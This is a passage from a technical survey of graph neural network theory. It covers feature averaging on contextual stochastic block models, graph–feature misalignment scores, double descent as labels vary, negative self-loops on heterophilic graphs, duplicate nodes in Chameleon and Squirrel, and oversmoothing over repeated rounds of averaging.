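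Real graphs are often much sparser than the theorem assumes. For a graph the size of Cora, (log N)² is about 62, while a paper in Cora has about four links on average. The theorem only concerns growth rates, so this gap does not prove that it fails on Cora, but it makes the theorem a poor guide to such graphs. In simulations with 400 nodes and 60 features, Baranwal and colleagues found that averaging did no better than logistic regression on the raw features when the link probabilities were below (log N)²/N, here about 0.09.

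The density conditions also make the problem easier than it may appear, because they force the graph signal λ = (2h − 1)√D to grow without limit. A method could then eventually find the two groups almost perfectly from the graph alone. The theorem compares a linear classifier with and without averaging, but doesn't establish that averaging is a good way to use the graph.

### New graphs and noisy links

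The separating hyperplane in the proof passes midway between the two class means, at right angles to the line that joins them. Averaging moves the means closer together but leaves both the midpoint and the direction of the line unchanged. The same hyperplane therefore works for graphs with other link probabilities. Baranwal and colleagues proved that a classifier trained on one graph also has a small loss on a new, independent graph with a different size and different values of p and q, provided that the class means are the same and the new graph meets the same conditions. The bound on the loss is proportional to

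exp(−½ R Δ (p′ − q′)/(p′ + q′)),

where R is the maximum length of the weight vector and p′ and q′ are the link probabilities of the new graph.

The original theorem is about homophilic graphs, but Baranwal's restatement also covers heterophilic ones, as long as p − q has the same sign in the training and test graphs. If the sign differs between the two, the averaged classes swap sides of the decision boundary and the classifier gets most nodes wrong, like the classifier with 17% accuracy above.

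Averaging over a noisy graph can hurt even when the sign is right. Baranwal and colleagues trained a classifier with p = 0.5 and q = 0.1, then raised q towards 0.5 on the test graphs. When the class means were only 2/√F apart, averaging gave a much lower test error than the raw features, even with q close to p. When the means were 16/√F apart, classification from the raw features was already nearly perfect. Averaging still helped when q was small, but as q approached p, its error rose above that of the classifier without the graph.

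The same pattern appeared on real data, including Cora, in tests that picked out one class at a time and added random links between classes. Averaging initially beat the raw features in five of the six cases shown, but it lost its advantage as more links were added. In the sixth case, averaging was worse at every level of added links. The raw features alone had an error of only about 8% there, so averaging had little feature noise to remove.

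### When the graph and the features disagree

In real data, unlike in the CSBM, the links and the features may reflect different things. For example, friendships may depend on where people live, while the label to predict is their profession. If there are two equally common professions, h is close to 0.5, and averaging removes the class signal however good the features are.

Ayday and colleagues analysed such disagreements with the exact error formula from the previous section. They first published it as Ayday, Sabanayagam and Ghoshdastidar (2025), *Why Does Your Graph Neural Network Fail on Some Graphs?*, and gave it its present title, which puts the criticism of benchmarks first, in March 2026. The simplified term given there assumed that the true weights have no preferred direction. The full formula also allows for weights that favour some patterns on the graph over others. If ℓ_i is the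 Laplacian eigenvalue of pattern i, near 0 for a smooth pattern and near 2 for one that changes sign across most links, then

error = Σ_i (ν² b_i t_i + ν a_i²) / (a_i + ν)², with a_i = g(ℓ_i)^(2K) f_i.

As before, b_i is the pattern's strength in the hidden features, a_i is its strength in the averaged features, and ν is the noise per label. We also write f_i for the pattern's strength in the observed features before averaging, g for the factor by which one round of averaging multiplies the pattern, and t_i for the average squared weight that the true labelling rule gives to the pattern. The error is the squared difference between the scores and the noise-free targets, over all nodes.

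An example with two patterns shows how averaging can help or hurt. One pattern is perfectly smooth and the other perfectly rough, each has b = f = 1, and ν = 0.1. A filter keeps the smooth pattern and deletes the rough one. If the labels depend only on the smooth pattern (t = 2 and t = 0), the error falls from 0.18 to 0.10, because the model no longer uses the rough pattern to fit label noise. If the labels depend only on the rough pattern, the error rises from 0.18 to 2.1. When label noise is low, deleting a useful pattern raises the error much more than deleting a useless one lowers it.

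The full formula also requires the true weights of different patterns to be uncorrelated. One assumption from the previous section was that the labelled nodes have the same feature covariance as the whole graph. Ayday and colleagues show that this assumption changes the error only by order 1/√N if F is small and a fixed fraction of nodes has labels. With 140 labels and 1,433 features, as on Cora, the assumption cannot hold, because the covariance of 140 nodes has rank at most 140. The formula is therefore of little use for studying overfitting when labels are scarce.

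### A score for misalignment

If averaging deletes a pattern completely, a_i is 0 and the term becomes b_i t_i, so the model loses everything the pattern contributed to the labels, and more labels cannot restore it. When all patterns have equal weight (t_i = 1), Ayday and colleagues call the sum of these losses misalignment. It measures how much of the target lies outside the space of predictions a linear classifier can produce from the averaged features. Divided by the total size of the target, it runs from 0, when the classifier can reproduce the target exactly, to 1, when it cannot reproduce any of it.

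On the three-node path from the first section, let the target and the single feature both be (1, 0, 0). The raw feature fits the target perfectly, so the score is 0. One round of averaging turns the feature into (0.50, 0.41, 0). No multiple of this equals the target, so the score rises to 0.4.

In an extreme case of misalignment, Ayday and colleagues took two copies of Cora with no links between them and made each copy a class, so every link joined nodes of the same class and edge homophily was 1. When the copies had identical features, a GCN did no better than guessing. Each node had a counterpart in the other copy with the same features and neighbourhood, so the GCN had to give both the same prediction and was always wrong about one of them. When the features were random instead, the GCN performed well. Random features contain no information about the class, but they distinguish the nodes,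 and averaging makes each node resemble others in its own copy.

In this example, the links completely determine the label, but the GCN can use them only by multiplying them with the features. A classifier could instead take each node's row of the propagation matrix and its raw features as separate inputs. The row shows which nodes are neighbours, so it differs between twins.

Ayday and colleagues compared the two approaches on six real datasets, using networks with one hidden layer of 64 ReLU units and labels for 5% of the nodes. Because the networks were nonlinear, the comparison also tested whether the score is useful beyond the theory. On the citation networks Cora and Citeseer, misalignment was low and averaging did well. On a less common dataset of Wikipedia articles, misalignment was high, averaging did poorly, and the unmultiplied inputs worked better. On Actor, misalignment was in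 between and the unmultiplied inputs had only a small advantage.

Chameleon and Squirrel also had low scores, although they are heterophilic. Their links and features may agree, but the score also falls when there are many features. If the averaged features have as many linearly independent columns as the graph has nodes, a linear classifier can reproduce any labels, and the score is 0. Chameleon has 2,277 nodes and 2,325 features, so its low score is weak evidence of agreement. In these tests, the score also used the labels of all nodes, including the test nodes, so it is better suited to checking a benchmark than to choosing a model for a graph with few known labels.

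### Rough labels and smooth filters

The formula applies to any linear model whose averaging multiplies each pattern by a known factor. Ayday and colleagues list this factor for more than ten architectures. For their version of the GCN it is 2 − ℓ, which deletes the roughest patterns. GraphSAGE keeps a node's own features in separate columns from its neighbours' mean, so its combined squared factor is 1 + (1 − ℓ)². This gives equal weight to the smoothest and roughest patterns and less weight to those in between. PPNP, which spreads features by a variant of Google's PageRank, keeps mainly smooth patterns, while GPR-GNN learns its coefficients and can also keep rough patterns. For these two PageRank-based models the factor is approximate, because it assumes that all nodes have similar degrees.

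To study homophily, they vary the strengths b_i. On a fully homophilic graph, b_i falls from 1 for the smoothest pattern to 0 for the roughest, and on a fully heterophilic one it rises from 0 to 1. They give the observed features the same strengths, f_i = b_i. With equal weights on all patterns, the error is smallest when a_i = b_i. This is already true before any averaging, so a classifier that ignores the graph has the lowest error at every level of homophily. The comparison can therefore show how much each filter damages the signal, but it cannot show that averaging helps.

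Linearised models help to explain how a smoothing filter can cope with heterophily. Suppose a heterophilic graph has a rough pattern with ℓ = 1.8 and b = f = 0.9. A GCN filter, scaled so that its largest factor is 1, multiplies this pattern by 0.1. With ν = 0.1, filtering raises the error from 0.09 to 0.76. With ν = 0.001, the error after filtering is 0.01, because the labels are clean enough for the classifier to amplify what is left of the pattern. At ℓ = 2 the filter removes the pattern completely, so the classifier cannot recover it.

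Ayday and colleagues find that the effect of homophily depends on the graph's largest eigenvalue. For graphs with a symmetric spectrum, the error of a one-layer linear GCN falls as homophily increases if that eigenvalue is 2 and ν is above 0.1. If the eigenvalue is below 2 and ν is small enough, the error rises with homophily. Cora's largest eigenvalue is 2, and Squirrel's is lower. In their experiments, adding links between classes made a GCN more accurate on Squirrel. When they added up to 15,000 such links to Cora, accuracy first fell, then recovered as the largest eigenvalue shrank.

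This last experiment doesn't establish that the eigenvalue caused the recovery. The added links followed class-specific patterns, so they also made the neighbourhoods of different classes easier to tell apart, which is how Ma and colleagues explain the recovery. When they added random links between classes instead, accuracy did not recover, although adding many such links should also lower the largest eigenvalue. A smaller eigenvalue therefore doesn't seem to be enough without distinct neighbourhoods.

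### Attention in an exact formula

A graph attention network (GAT) computes the weight of each neighbour from the features of the two nodes instead of using fixed weights, so the formula does not cover it directly. Ayday and colleagues replace it with an idealised model in which the factor g(ℓ) for each eigenvalue can take any value and is set to minimise the true error. They treat Specformer, which applies attention to the eigenvalues, in the same way, but allow a different factor for every pattern, even when several patterns share an eigenvalue.

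The two idealised models differ only where eigenvalues repeat. Suppose two patterns have the same eigenvalue, with b t = 0 for one and 2 for the other, and ν = 0.1. The idealised Specformer deletes the first and strengthens the second, which gives an error of 0.10. The idealised GAT must treat both alike, so its best error is 0.18.

To test this, Ayday and colleagues trained the real networks on one to nine separate rings of 80 nodes with random features, where each ring was its own class. Specformer stayed nearly perfect, while GAT's accuracy fell as they added rings and more eigenvalues repeated. However, each new ring also added a class, so the accuracy of random guessing fell from 100% with one ring to 11% with nine. The two-layer GAT also used only nodes up to two links away, whereas Specformer uses the whole graph. The result fits the theory, but the extra classes or GAT's shorter range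 could also have contributed to it.

The idealisation also favours attention, because a real GAT has to find good weights from the features. Baranwal proves that in the CSBM, if the features are too weak, no attention mechanism of this kind can distinguish links within a class from links between classes. Ayday and colleagues leave a direct analysis of attention to future work.

### Do benchmarks favour averaging?

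Cora, Citeseer, Chameleon and Squirrel all have low misalignment, and Ayday and colleagues conclude from this that common benchmarks favour models that multiply the graph with the features. Researchers who test new models on such data would then tend to keep designs that depend on alignment and would rarely notice where those designs fail. Ayday and colleagues add that much of the theory has the same bias, because the CSBM assumes alignment.

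The point about theory is clearly right, and the one about benchmarks is plausible. But six datasets are a small sample, and Chameleon's score may be low for another reason. Popular benchmarks also do not all favour the GCN. Ma and colleagues found that on Actor, Cornell, Wisconsin and Texas, it lost to a neural network that does not use links.

*Graph Label Alignment* (2026) offers some support from a different task, the classification of whole graphs. It measures how easily one can read the labels from the structure or the pooled features before training a GNN. Standard models did well on datasets where this was easy. On datasets where it was hard, changing only the part of the network that processes the graph brought limited gains. The ranking of architectures on one kind of dataset may therefore be a poor guide to their ranking on the other.

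## How does test error depend on the number of labels, the noise and the self-loops?

A classifier trained on a limited number of labels gets its weights partly wrong, and these errors can cancel the benefit of averaging. Shi and colleagues calculated the size of these errors for one round of averaging on the CSBM and expressed the test error in terms of the labelled fraction ρ, the graph signal λ, the feature signal μ, the ratio γ = N/F and the ridge penalty r.

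### Growing the graph and the features together

The basic model is a little simpler than SGC. It adds up the features of a node's neighbours, divides the sum by √d, where d is the average degree, and multiplies the result by weights fitted with ridge regression. It has no self-loops, so it doesn't use a node's own features to compute that node's score.

Shi and colleagues study the limit in which N, F and the number of labels M = ρN grow in fixed proportion. The number of labels per weight, M/F = γρ, then stays the same, so overfitting persists on graphs of any size. If F stayed fixed instead, the number of labels per weight would grow with the graph and overfitting would eventually disappear. Random fluctuations do disappear in the proportional limit, so the test error approaches a single number.

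### The replica method step by step

Finding this number requires averaging the error of the trained weights over all random graphs and features. The replica method, which physicists developed for disordered magnets, does this in five steps.

1. Treat the training loss as an energy, and give every possible weight vector a probability proportional to exp(−β · loss). As β grows, the probability concentrates on the trained weights.
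2. Let T be the total of exp(−β · loss) over all weight vectors. If one adds t times the test error to the loss, the rate at which ln T changes with t reveals the test error. The task is now to average ln T over the random data.
3. Powers are easier to average than logarithms, so replace the average of ln T by the limit of (1/n) ln(average of Tⁿ) as n goes to 0. For a whole number n, Tⁿ describes n copies (replicas) of the model, each with its own weights but all with the same data.
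4. Average over the data. The copies then affect one another only through a few summary numbers, such as how closely their scores match the labels. Assume that the copies are interchangeable, which leaves six numbers to find.
5. Let n go to 0 and solve the six equations that these numbers satisfy.

The method is not rigorous because the fourth step makes sense only when n, the number of copies, is a whole number, while the fifth needs n close to 0. The risk of a wrong result seems small for this model. The loss has a single minimum, which makes it reasonable to treat the copies as interchangeable, and Shi and colleagues obtained the same error formulas for r = 0 from random matrix theory, which does not use replicas. However, both calculations start from a Gaussian matrix instead of a graph.

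### Replacing the graph with Gaussian numbers

After the division by √d, an entry of the adjacency matrix equals 1/√d if there is a link and 0 otherwise. The Gaussian substitute has the entries

λ y_i y_j / N + noise with variance 1/N.

The substitute matrix matches the variance of the real entries and how they depend on the two classes, but its individual entries look quite different. With N = 5,000 and d = 30, a row of the real matrix contains about 30 entries of 0.18 and thousands of zeros, while a row of the substitute contains 5,000 small numbers with a typical size of 0.014. The model only uses sums over a row, though, and for both matrices these sums are close to Gaussian because they add many small independent contributions.

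Shi and colleagues conjecture that the replacement leaves the training error, test error and accuracy unchanged in the limit, for any filter that is a polynomial in the adjacency matrix. The conjecture requires the average degree to grow with N, but more slowly than N. They support it with a replica calculation for one round of averaging. In their simulations, the difference between the two kinds of matrix shrank roughly as 1/√N. For two rounds, the evidence is numerical.

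Duranthon and Zdeborová found that with 1,000 nodes, an average degree of about 20 was enough for the difference to disappear. Cora has only about four links per node, so the formula might be inaccurate for a graph that sparse, even if the CSBM had generated it.

### The formula without a penalty

For r = 0 and γρ above 1, which means more labels than features, the test error is

γρ(γ + μ) / [(γρ − 1)(γ + λ²(μ + 1) + μ)].

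Since the labels are ±1, a model that gives every node a score of 0 has a squared error of 1. For γ = 5 and λ = μ = 1, the formulas give these values:

| Labelled fraction ρ | Labels per feature | Training error | Test error | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.15 | 3.75 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.45 | 1.25 | 62% |
| 1 (limit) | 5 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 66% |

When a quarter of the nodes are labelled, the model fits its training labels well, but its error on the other nodes is far higher than that of a model that always predicts 0. Its accuracy is still above chance because accuracy depends only on the signs of the scores.

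The formula can be written as a product of two factors. The first is γρ/(γρ − 1), or M/(M − F), which also appears in ordinary least squares. It is the amount by which estimating F weights from M labels multiplies the test error, and it equals 5 in the first row of the table and 1.25 in the last.

The second factor is the error that the best possible weights would have:

1/(1 + λ²s), with s = (1 + μ)/(γ + μ).

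Here s is the share of the label pattern that a weighted sum of the feature columns can reproduce. If the features contain no class signal, F random columns reproduce a share F/N = 1/γ of any pattern. As μ grows, s approaches 1. Throughout the table, s is 1/3, so this factor is 0.75.

Noise in the graph and noise in the features therefore have different effects. If the graph is pure noise (λ = 0), the second factor is 1 however good the features are, because the model adds up the features of randomly chosen nodes and does not use the node's own. If the features are pure noise (μ = 0), the model can still learn from the graph, since random features help to tell the nodes apart. Starting from λ = μ = 1, making the features perfect lowers the second factor only from 0.75 to 0.5, whereas raising λ to 3 lowers it to 0.25.

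The formula depends on λ only through λ², so a heterophilic graph is as useful as a homophilic one with the same signal strength. This equivalence no longer holds once the model has self-loops.

### Why more labels can make the model worse

As γρ falls towards 1, the first factor grows without limit. The peak lies at M = F, where there are as many labels as features. With fewer labels than features, many weight vectors fit all the labels perfectly, and ridge regression with a vanishing penalty picks the shortest one. At M = F only one weight vector fits perfectly, and it may need very large weights to reproduce every label, including those of nodes whose neighbours point to the wrong class. With more labels than features, a perfect fit is no longer possible, and the errors partly average out.

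A model with one feature shows the problem. Suppose the only labelled node has label +1 and an averaged feature of 0.05. The weight that fits this label exactly is w = 1/0.05 = 20, so an unlabelled node with an averaged feature of −1 gets a score of −20. If a second labelled node has label +1 and an averaged feature of 1, the least-squares weight drops to about 1.05.

A ridge penalty limits the weight even with one label. If the averaged feature is 0.05, a penalty of rρ = 0.1 reduces the weight from 20 to 0.05/(0.05² + 0.1) = 0.49. If the feature is 1, the same penalty only reduces the weight from 1 to 0.91. Ridge regression therefore mainly shrinks the directions in which the data contain little information, which are the directions that cause the peak.

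The same thing happens in the table, where the mean score of an unlabelled node in class +1 is 0.25 in all three rows but the variance falls from 3.2 to 0.7 and then to 0.4. At the peak, the variance is infinite and accuracy drops to 50%. Shi and colleagues show that for γ = 5, λ = 2 and μ = 1, a penalty of r = 0.1 still leaves a clear peak, but with r = 2 the error falls and the accuracy rises steadily as labels are added.

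This is double descent. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces it back to about three decades before the recent interest in it and shows that it also occurs in a linear model, so it isn't specific to deep networks. Most studies plot the error against the number of weights. On a real graph the number of features is fixed, so Shi and colleagues vary the number of labels instead.

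The shape of the curve depends on the noise and on γ. With a small penalty and a very noisy graph, the test error rises as soon as the first labels are added. With a less noisy graph, it falls first and then rises to the peak. If there are more features than nodes (γ below 1), the number of labels can't reach the number of features, so the error doesn't fall a second time. For γ = 0.1, λ = 1, μ = 5 and almost no penalty, accuracy rises briefly and then falls for nearly the whole range of ρ.

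### Double descent on real graphs

On Cora, the formula gives a peak at ρ = 1,433/2,708 = 0.53, far above the 0.05 of the standard split. Shi and colleagues varied the labelled fraction on Cora, on Chameleon and on Texas, a network of 183 university web pages with 1,703 features each.

They compared four models: a single linear layer, a two-layer GCN with ReLUs, the same network with dropout (which switches off random units during training), and a version with dropout and cross-entropy loss. As mentioned earlier, the two-layer ReLU network on Cora kept the linear layer's peak in test error but not its drop in accuracy. A few very large scores could explain this, since they can dominate the squared error without changing many signs. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the ReLU, because the two-layer network has more layers and weights than the linear model.

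On Texas, where γ is only 0.11, the linear layer's accuracy fell almost steadily as labels were added, as the theory predicts for such a small γ. But Texas is a poor test case because one of its five classes consists of a single page (Platonov, Diskin and colleagues, 2023, *A critical look at the evaluation of GNNs under heterophily*).

As predicted, double descent also became more pronounced when Shi and colleagues replaced 30% of Cora's links with random ones and randomised 30% of the feature entries. It then appeared in the test error even of networks with dropout. On Chameleon, they replaced between 0% and 100% of the links. The linear layer had a non-monotonic error curve on the original graph, but stronger models developed one only as more links were replaced.

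Shi and colleagues' experiments favoured overfitting because they trained for 10,000 steps with very weak weight decay and kept the weights with the lowest training loss. Practitioners usually stop earlier, when validation error stops improving. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that double descent has little practical relevance because it is not expected to appear with early stopping. The peak on graphs is therefore better understood as a sign of too little regularisation than as a reason to collect fewer labels.

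### Strong penalties and other losses

Duranthon and Zdeborová used their more general calculation to compare squared error, logistic loss and hinge loss (used in support vector machines) at γ = 4 and ρ = 0.1, with weak and strong signals. On the CSBM, accuracy kept rising with the penalty strength r and was highest in the limit of an infinite penalty.

An infinite penalty sounds as if it should destroy the model, and it does push all weights towards zero. But it leaves their direction intact, and the direction alone determines the signs of the scores. In the ridge formula, the penalty eventually outweighs the matrix Z_LᵀZ_L, which leaves

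w* ≈ Z_Lᵀ y_L / (rρ).

The classifier then adds the averaged features of the labelled nodes in class +1 and subtracts those of the labelled nodes in class −1. It doesn't invert a data matrix, so the test error has no peak. For the parameters in the table, accuracy rises from 56%, 62% and 66% to 63%, 65% and 67%. With only 10% of the nodes labelled, accuracy is 59%, higher than the unpenalised model's accuracy with 25% labelled.

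This also explains why the choice of loss hardly matters at the best penalty. When scores are close to zero, each of the three losses is nearly a straight line that falls as the score moves towards the correct label, so all three lead to the same direction. The losses differ when the penalty is small. The peak for squared error is always at γρ = 1, while the peak for the other two is milder, moves with λ and the self-loop weight, and can disappear when the graph signal is strong.

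The result depends on how the data are generated. In a second random graph model, Duranthon and Zdeborová produced the labels from a linear rule on the features instead of shifting the features by class. A very strong penalty was close to the best there, but not always the best. They did not explore all parameters.

### The distance to the best possible accuracy

The CSBM specifies how the data are generated, so the graph, the features, the known labels and the model's parameters determine the probability that each unlabelled node belongs to class +1. Choosing the more probable class for every node gives the Bayes-optimal accuracy, which is the highest average accuracy any method can achieve. Duranthon and Zdeborová (2023), in *Optimal Inference in Contextual Stochastic Block Models*, give a nonlinear algorithm that they conjecture reaches this accuracy on large graphs.

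One round of averaging falls well short of the optimal accuracy. For λ = 1.5, μ = 3, γ = 4 and ρ = 0.1, the formulas give an accuracy of 79% without self-loops and 86% with the best self-loop weight, while the optimum is about 99%. Duranthon and Zdeborová found the size of this gap remarkable, since well-regularised regression often comes very close to the optimum in ordinary classification without a graph. A better loss or penalty does not close the gap. They later showed that more rounds of averaging do much better.

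The gap persists when the graph becomes very informative. At large λ, the share of misclassified nodes falls roughly as

exp(−aλ²), with a = (1 + μ)/(2(1 + γ + μ)),

whereas for the optimal method a = 1. With μ = 3 and γ = 4, a is 0.25, so the linear model needs about twice the graph signal to reach the same error. The number of labels does not appear in a, so collecting more of them does not improve this rate.

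The feature signal does appear in it, which reveals a weakness of the model. When λ is large, the graph alone is enough to classify the nodes at the optimal rate. But the linear model can use the graph only by multiplying it with the features, so noisy features limit how much the model can learn from the graph.

Part of the gap arises simply because the model averages over links in only one direction, while the optimal method uses both. The calculation uses a directed graph, in which the links from i to j and from j to i are separate random draws. Combining the two directions multiplies λ by √2, which would double a for the linear model. The upper limit of a would then be 1 instead of 1/2, though a would approach this limit only for very strong features or very small γ.

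### Why a self-loop can have the wrong sign

So far, a node's own features have mostly been left out. The usual remedy is a self-loop, but on heterophilic graphs it can do harm. Take the single feature from the previous section, ±m plus noise with standard deviation s, and a node with d neighbours, a fraction h of them in its own class. If the node adds its own feature with weight k to the sum over its neighbours, the signal-to-noise ratio changes by the factor

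|(2h − 1)d + k| / √(d + k²).

With d = 10 and h = 0.2, the neighbours contribute −6 because most of them belong to the other class. An ordinary self-loop (k = 1) changes the total to −5 because the node's own signal cancels part of its neighbours' signal. A negative self-loop (k = −1) reinforces the neighbours' signal, giving −7. For m/s = 0.5, accuracy is 77% with the ordinary self-loop, 83% with none and 85% with the negative one.

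A model with separate weights for a node and its neighbours, such as GraphSAGE, can learn the right sign from the data. SGC applies the same weights to both, so someone has to choose the sign in advance.

The eigenvectors of the adjacency matrix also show this. For two linked nodes, they are (1, 1), with eigenvalue 1, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue −1. A self-loop of weight k on each node adds k to both eigenvalues. With k = 1 they become 2 and 0, so one round of averaging removes the difference between the nodes, which is the signal if they belong to different classes. With k = −1 they become 0 and −2, so only the difference remains.

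Shi and colleagues confirmed the effect with an exact calculation, which for self-loops assumes no penalty and uninformative features. The best self-loop weight was negative for heterophilic graphs and positive for homophilic ones. In the Gaussian model, the two cases are symmetric because changing the signs of both λ and the self-loop weight leaves the error unchanged. Heterophilic graphs are therefore harder for a standard GCN in this setting because its self-loop weight is fixed and positive.

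### How large should the self-loop be?

The factor above is largest at k = 1/(2h − 1), which is −1.7 in the example. The theory measures the self-loop weight on a different scale, because it divides every link by √d. On that scale the best weight is

c = k/√d = 1/((2h − 1)√d) = 1/λ.

The noisier the graph, the more a node should rely on its own features.

This short derivation ignores that the weights have to be learned. Duranthon and Zdeborová account for this learning and still find that, with a strong penalty, the best c is proportional to 1/λ when λ is very small or very large. The constant of proportionality at large λ is (1 + μ + γ)/γ, which equals 2 for μ = 3 and γ = 4. At small λ, with the same μ and γ and 10% of the nodes labelled, it is about 1.04. In simulations with λ between 0.5 and 4, λc stayed fairly close to 1, and Duranthon and Zdeborová conjecture that c = 1/λ is a good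 approximation more generally.

The rule also held with less artificial features, when photographs of pullovers and coats from Fashion-MNIST served as the features of 12,000 nodes, but the links still came from a random graph model with a known λ. On a real graph one would first have to estimate λ, and with more than two classes a single number may not be enough. The exact value of c also matters less when the graph is very informative, because c does not change the rate a.

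### Gains on Chameleon and Squirrel

Shi and colleagues tested negative self-loops in a two-layer ReLU GCN with 128 hidden units on Chameleon and Squirrel. Removing the usual self-loop improved accuracy on both, and the best weights were between −1 and −0.5. Compared with no self-loop, the best weight raised accuracy from 75.81% ± 1.69 to 76.29% ± 1.22 on Chameleon and from 67.19% ± 1.48 to 68.62% ± 2.13 on Squirrel (± gives the standard deviation over data splits). In FSGNN, a stronger model that combines several filters, adding negative self-loops raised accuracy from 78.27% to 78.96% on Chameleon and from 74.10% to 74.34% on Squirrel.

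All four gains are smaller than the spreads. The effect could still be real, because most of the spread comes from the splits, which were the same for both versions. Comparing the versions split by split could be more precise, but Shi and colleagues do not report this comparison. They also appear to have picked the best weight by its test accuracy, which would make the gains look slightly larger than they are.

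Other work supports the weaker claim that positive self-loops can hurt performance. *Neighbourhood Transformer* (2026) tested a different architecture and found that self-loops sometimes lowered accuracy on heterophilic graphs and did not improve it on four of five homophilic ones. Bose and Das (2025), in *Learning from Heterophilic Graphs*, showed that adding self-loops lowers the eigenvalues of the graph Laplacian, which is consistent with a filter that favours smooth patterns.

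### The duplicate nodes

A more serious problem with the two datasets is that more than half of the nodes in each are duplicates. Platonov and colleagues found 1,387 duplicates among the 2,277 nodes in Chameleon and 2,978 among the 5,201 in Squirrel. The classes in these Wikipedia graphs are ranges of a page's average monthly traffic. In Chameleon, for example, 92 nodes share the same 18 neighbours and the same traffic, 14,480 visits, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

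Duplicates of one article appear in both the training and the test set. A model can then classify a test node by recognising its neighbourhood from training, without learning anything general about heterophilic graphs. In Platonov and colleagues' tests, GraphSAGE classified 75% of the duplicates in Chameleon correctly, but only 46% of the other nodes. On Squirrel, the figures were 52% and 35%.

They then removed the duplicates and retrained the models. FSGNN's accuracy fell from 78% to 41% on Chameleon and from 69% to 36% on Squirrel. It had ranked first on both datasets among the models they compared, and it now ranked fourth on Chameleon and tenth on Squirrel. Their GCN's accuracy fell from 50% to 41% on Chameleon but stayed at 39% on Squirrel. How much a model gains from the duplicates therefore depends strongly on its design. *Efficient Dynamic Algorithms for Graph Neural Networks with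 Non-Linear Propagation* found lower accuracies for a GCN on the filtered graphs, 35.6% on Chameleon and 34.8% on Squirrel.

Shi and colleagues used the unfiltered datasets, and the duplicate nodes in them could have affected the self-loop test in particular. Duplicates share their neighbours but may have different features. Without a self-loop, one round of averaging gives them identical representations, so a model can easily give a test node the label of its duplicate in the training set. A self-loop of weight 1 makes the duplicates' representations differ, and a weight of −0.5 makes them differ half as much. Some of the improvement from removing or weakening the self-loop may therefore come from this leak rather than from heterophily.

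The evidence that the negative sign helps on real graphs depends largely on these datasets, although the derivation of the sign does not. The same caution applies to the high GCN accuracy that Ma and colleagues measured on Chameleon and Squirrel, because they also used the unfiltered graphs.

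## How many rounds of averaging help before smoothing erases the differences between nodes?

One round of averaging left a large gap to the Bayes-optimal accuracy. More rounds bring in information from more distant nodes but make the nodes more alike. SGC does all its averaging by multiplying the features by the fixed matrix S^K, so the eigenvalues of S determine exactly what K rounds do to the features.

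### Each pattern shrinks at its own rate

Any feature column is a sum of eigenvectors of S, the patterns introduced earlier. Let L = I − S be the Laplacian of the graph with self-loops. One round of averaging multiplies a pattern with Laplacian eigenvalue ℓ by 1 − ℓ, so K rounds multiply it by

(1 − ℓ)^K.

On the three-node path, S has the eigenvalues 1, 1/2 and −1/6. The feature (1, 0, 0) is the sum of three patterns, one for each eigenvalue, and after K rounds it has become

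(0.29, 0.35, 0.29) + (1/2)^K (0.50, 0, −0.50) + (−1/6)^K (0.21, −0.35, 0.21).

For K = 2 this gives (0.42, 0.34, 0.17), as before. After five rounds the values are (0.30, 0.35, 0.27), and after ten they are within 0.001 of their limit. The starting feature affects only the scale of the limit. Starting from (0, 1, 0) leads to 1.22 times the same limit, and starting from (1, 0, −1) leads to zero. The entries of the limit are proportional to √2, √3 and √2, the square roots of the degrees with self-loops, so apart from scale they depend only on how many links each node has.

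The same happens on any connected graph. Ayday and colleagues point out that S^K tends to a rank-one matrix, so every feature column becomes a multiple of the same pattern. Since all entries of that pattern are positive, a classifier without an intercept puts every node in the same class. With plain means instead of the GCN's weights, the limit no longer depends on node degree, and all nodes get the same value.

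However, the differences between nodes don't disappear completely at any finite K. After ten rounds, nodes 1 and 3 of the path still differ by 0.001, and a weight of 1,000 would restore the difference to 1. But a ridge penalty discourages such a large weight, and label noise makes it risky. The useful amount of smoothing therefore depends on how fast the useful patterns shrink compared with the noise, and on how much the classifier can amplify the remaining differences.

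### What self-loops do to the spectrum

Without self-loops, the normalised adjacency matrix of the path has the eigenvalues 1, 0 and −1. The pattern with eigenvalue −1 changes sign in every round and never shrinks, so features that start at (1, 0, 0) alternate forever between (0, 0.71, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.5). Self-loops change this eigenvalue to −1/6, and the pattern almost disappears after two rounds. They also change the middle eigenvalue from 0 to 1/2, so each round halves the difference between the two ends instead of removing it entirely.

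Wu, Zhang and colleagues, who introduced SGC, proved that adding positive self-loops lowers the largest Laplacian eigenvalue of any graph without isolated nodes. On Cora it falls from 2 to about 1.5, so one round multiplies the roughest pattern by −0.5 instead of −1. The combined factor is still negative after an odd number of rounds, though only −0.125 after three, so their claim that self-loops eliminate the effect of negative factors is slightly too strong.

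This works only if the self-loops are added before normalisation. An earlier form of the GCN filter added the identity matrix afterwards, so K rounds multiply each pattern by (2 − ℓ)^K. Six rounds would then multiply the smoothest pattern (ℓ = 0) by 64.

### When some smoothing beats none

The limit shows only that too many rounds are harmful. Keriven (2022), in *Not too little, not too much*, proved for the same linear model that a few rounds are useful and too many are harmful. The paper is another of the three on learned weights in Ayday and colleagues' survey.

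In his random graph, every node has a hidden position, and its features show only part of that position, such as one of two coordinates. The weight of the link between two nodes is exp(−½ · squared distance) plus a small constant, so the links carry information about the hidden part. The model replaces each node's features with their weighted mean over all nodes, repeats this K times and then fits ridge regression.

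The first theorem covers regression where the positions follow a Gaussian distribution and the labels are a noiseless linear function of them. If the graph is large enough and the constant small enough, then with high probability some finite number of rounds K > 0 gives a lower test error than both no averaging and endless averaging. The theorem assumes that one round lowers the error given by the formula for very large graphs. This comes close to assuming the result, so the interesting question is when the assumption holds.

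The useful number of rounds depends on how the nodes' positions vary. Along a direction with variance v, one round multiplies the positions by about v/(1 + v), so they shrink to about two thirds of their size when the variance is 2 and to about a third when it is 1/2. Averaging therefore removes low-variance directions first, which helps if the labels depend on a high-variance direction and the low-variance ones act as noise in the observed features.

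In Keriven's two-dimensional example, the labels depend only on the direction with variance 2, but the observed feature mixes both directions equally. With a small ridge penalty (0.01 in his formula), the test error as a share of the variance of the labels is:

| Rounds K | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 20% | 5.9% | 1.8% | 1.4% | 4.2% | 13% |

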